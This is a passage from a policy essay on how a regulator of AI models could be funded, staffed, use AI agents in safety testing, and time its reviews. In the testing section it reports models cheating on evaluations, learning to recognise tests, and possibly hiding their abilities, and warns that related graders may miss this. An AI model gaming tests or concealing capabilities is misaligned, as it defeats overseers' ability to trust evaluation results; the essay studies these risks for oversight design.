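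A regulator funded by a levy on the industry might go easy on it. The risk is smaller when a statute sets the levy, because companies then can't bargain over it or withhold it after an unwelcome decision. The levy should not depend on whether the regulator meets its deadlines, because that would give its managers a financial reason to approve models in the last week of the window.

Hiring would still be slow. Fifty people would be a large fraction of the few hundred specialists in the field, and many would come from METR or UK AISI, which would weaken both. Candidates from AI companies often hold shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, but note that shares in private companies are hard to sell quickly. A regulator could have these recruits start by reviewing other companies' models.

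### Letting AI agents do the testing

AI agents can already do parts of a review unaided. CAISI and OpenAI have both automated part of the search for attacks on a model. METR found in 2026 that agents can rebuild complex programs, so they can probably also write much of the software that connects a model to its tests. They can also read transcripts faster than any human team.

Nobody has published how many person-days this saves in a full review. If it cut each deep review from 160 person-days to 120, the regulator would need 48 people to test every model, down from 64, but would have to spend more on computing. Harder tests also cost money in other ways. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a cyber test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Ten would cost at least half of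 what CAISI can probably spend on computing in a year.

An AI company suggested to Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. This would be cheap and perhaps effective, but it would let an agent probe other people's systems. After the Hugging Face break-in, a human should approve the targets of every cyber test, and someone should watch while it runs.

People also need to check what the results mean. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied greatly depending on how METR treated its cheating, and software that reported only a score would have hidden the problem. Chan says models are cheating more and learning to recognize tests. An agent that grades transcripts can miss both, particularly if it is closely related to the model being tested. Regulators should use a grader from a different developer and have people read a random sample of the transcripts.

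Regulators should take most care with reassuring results. A specialist can repeat a successful attack reported by an agent in an hour or so, but if the agent reports that no attack worked, the model may be safe or the agent may have given up early. Only someone who knows the field can judge whether it tried hard enough. Automation will therefore save more time on models that turn out to be dangerous than on those the regulator wants to clear.

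### Rules for the clock

The review window should start when the file is complete and the testers have a working model. If it started at filing, a developer could use up the time by arguing over access. The regulator should have five working days to say what is missing. After that, the file would count as complete, so that an overloaded office could not keep delaying the start of the window.

After that, the regulator should be able to stop the clock only by requesting specific information in writing, and the clock should resume on the day the answer arrives. Allowing only one such request per review, in the first ten days of a 30-day window, would force reviewers to read the file early and ask everything at once. New questions will come up during testing, but the regulator can ask those without stopping the clock. The law should also forbid "voluntary" suspensions like those chemical companies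 grant EPA, because a company that needs approval can hardly refuse.

The regulator should be able to extend the window once, by up to 30 days, for a reason it states in writing. A broken test, a late change to the model or signs that the model was hiding its abilities would qualify. A staff shortage should not, or extensions would soon become routine. Some officials would invent another reason, so a senior official should sign each extension and the developer should be able to challenge it. With a ten-day stop and a full extension, a 30-day review would take at most 70 days, which is longer than the 60 days Anthropic took to replace Opus 5.

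Finally, the regulator should publish, for every notice, the filing date, the date the clock started, each stop and its cause, any extension, and the decision date. It should report both the time it spent on the review and the developer's total wait, since the FDA met its targets for device reviews in years when companies were waiting longer. The record should also show which models the regulator tested, which it reviewed only on paper, and which went to market because time ran out. None of this would reveal a test or a trade secret, and the regulator could delay an entry until the model was public. The regulator should also list any cleared model it later had to restrict, because a record of speed alone would encourage hasty approvals just before the deadline.
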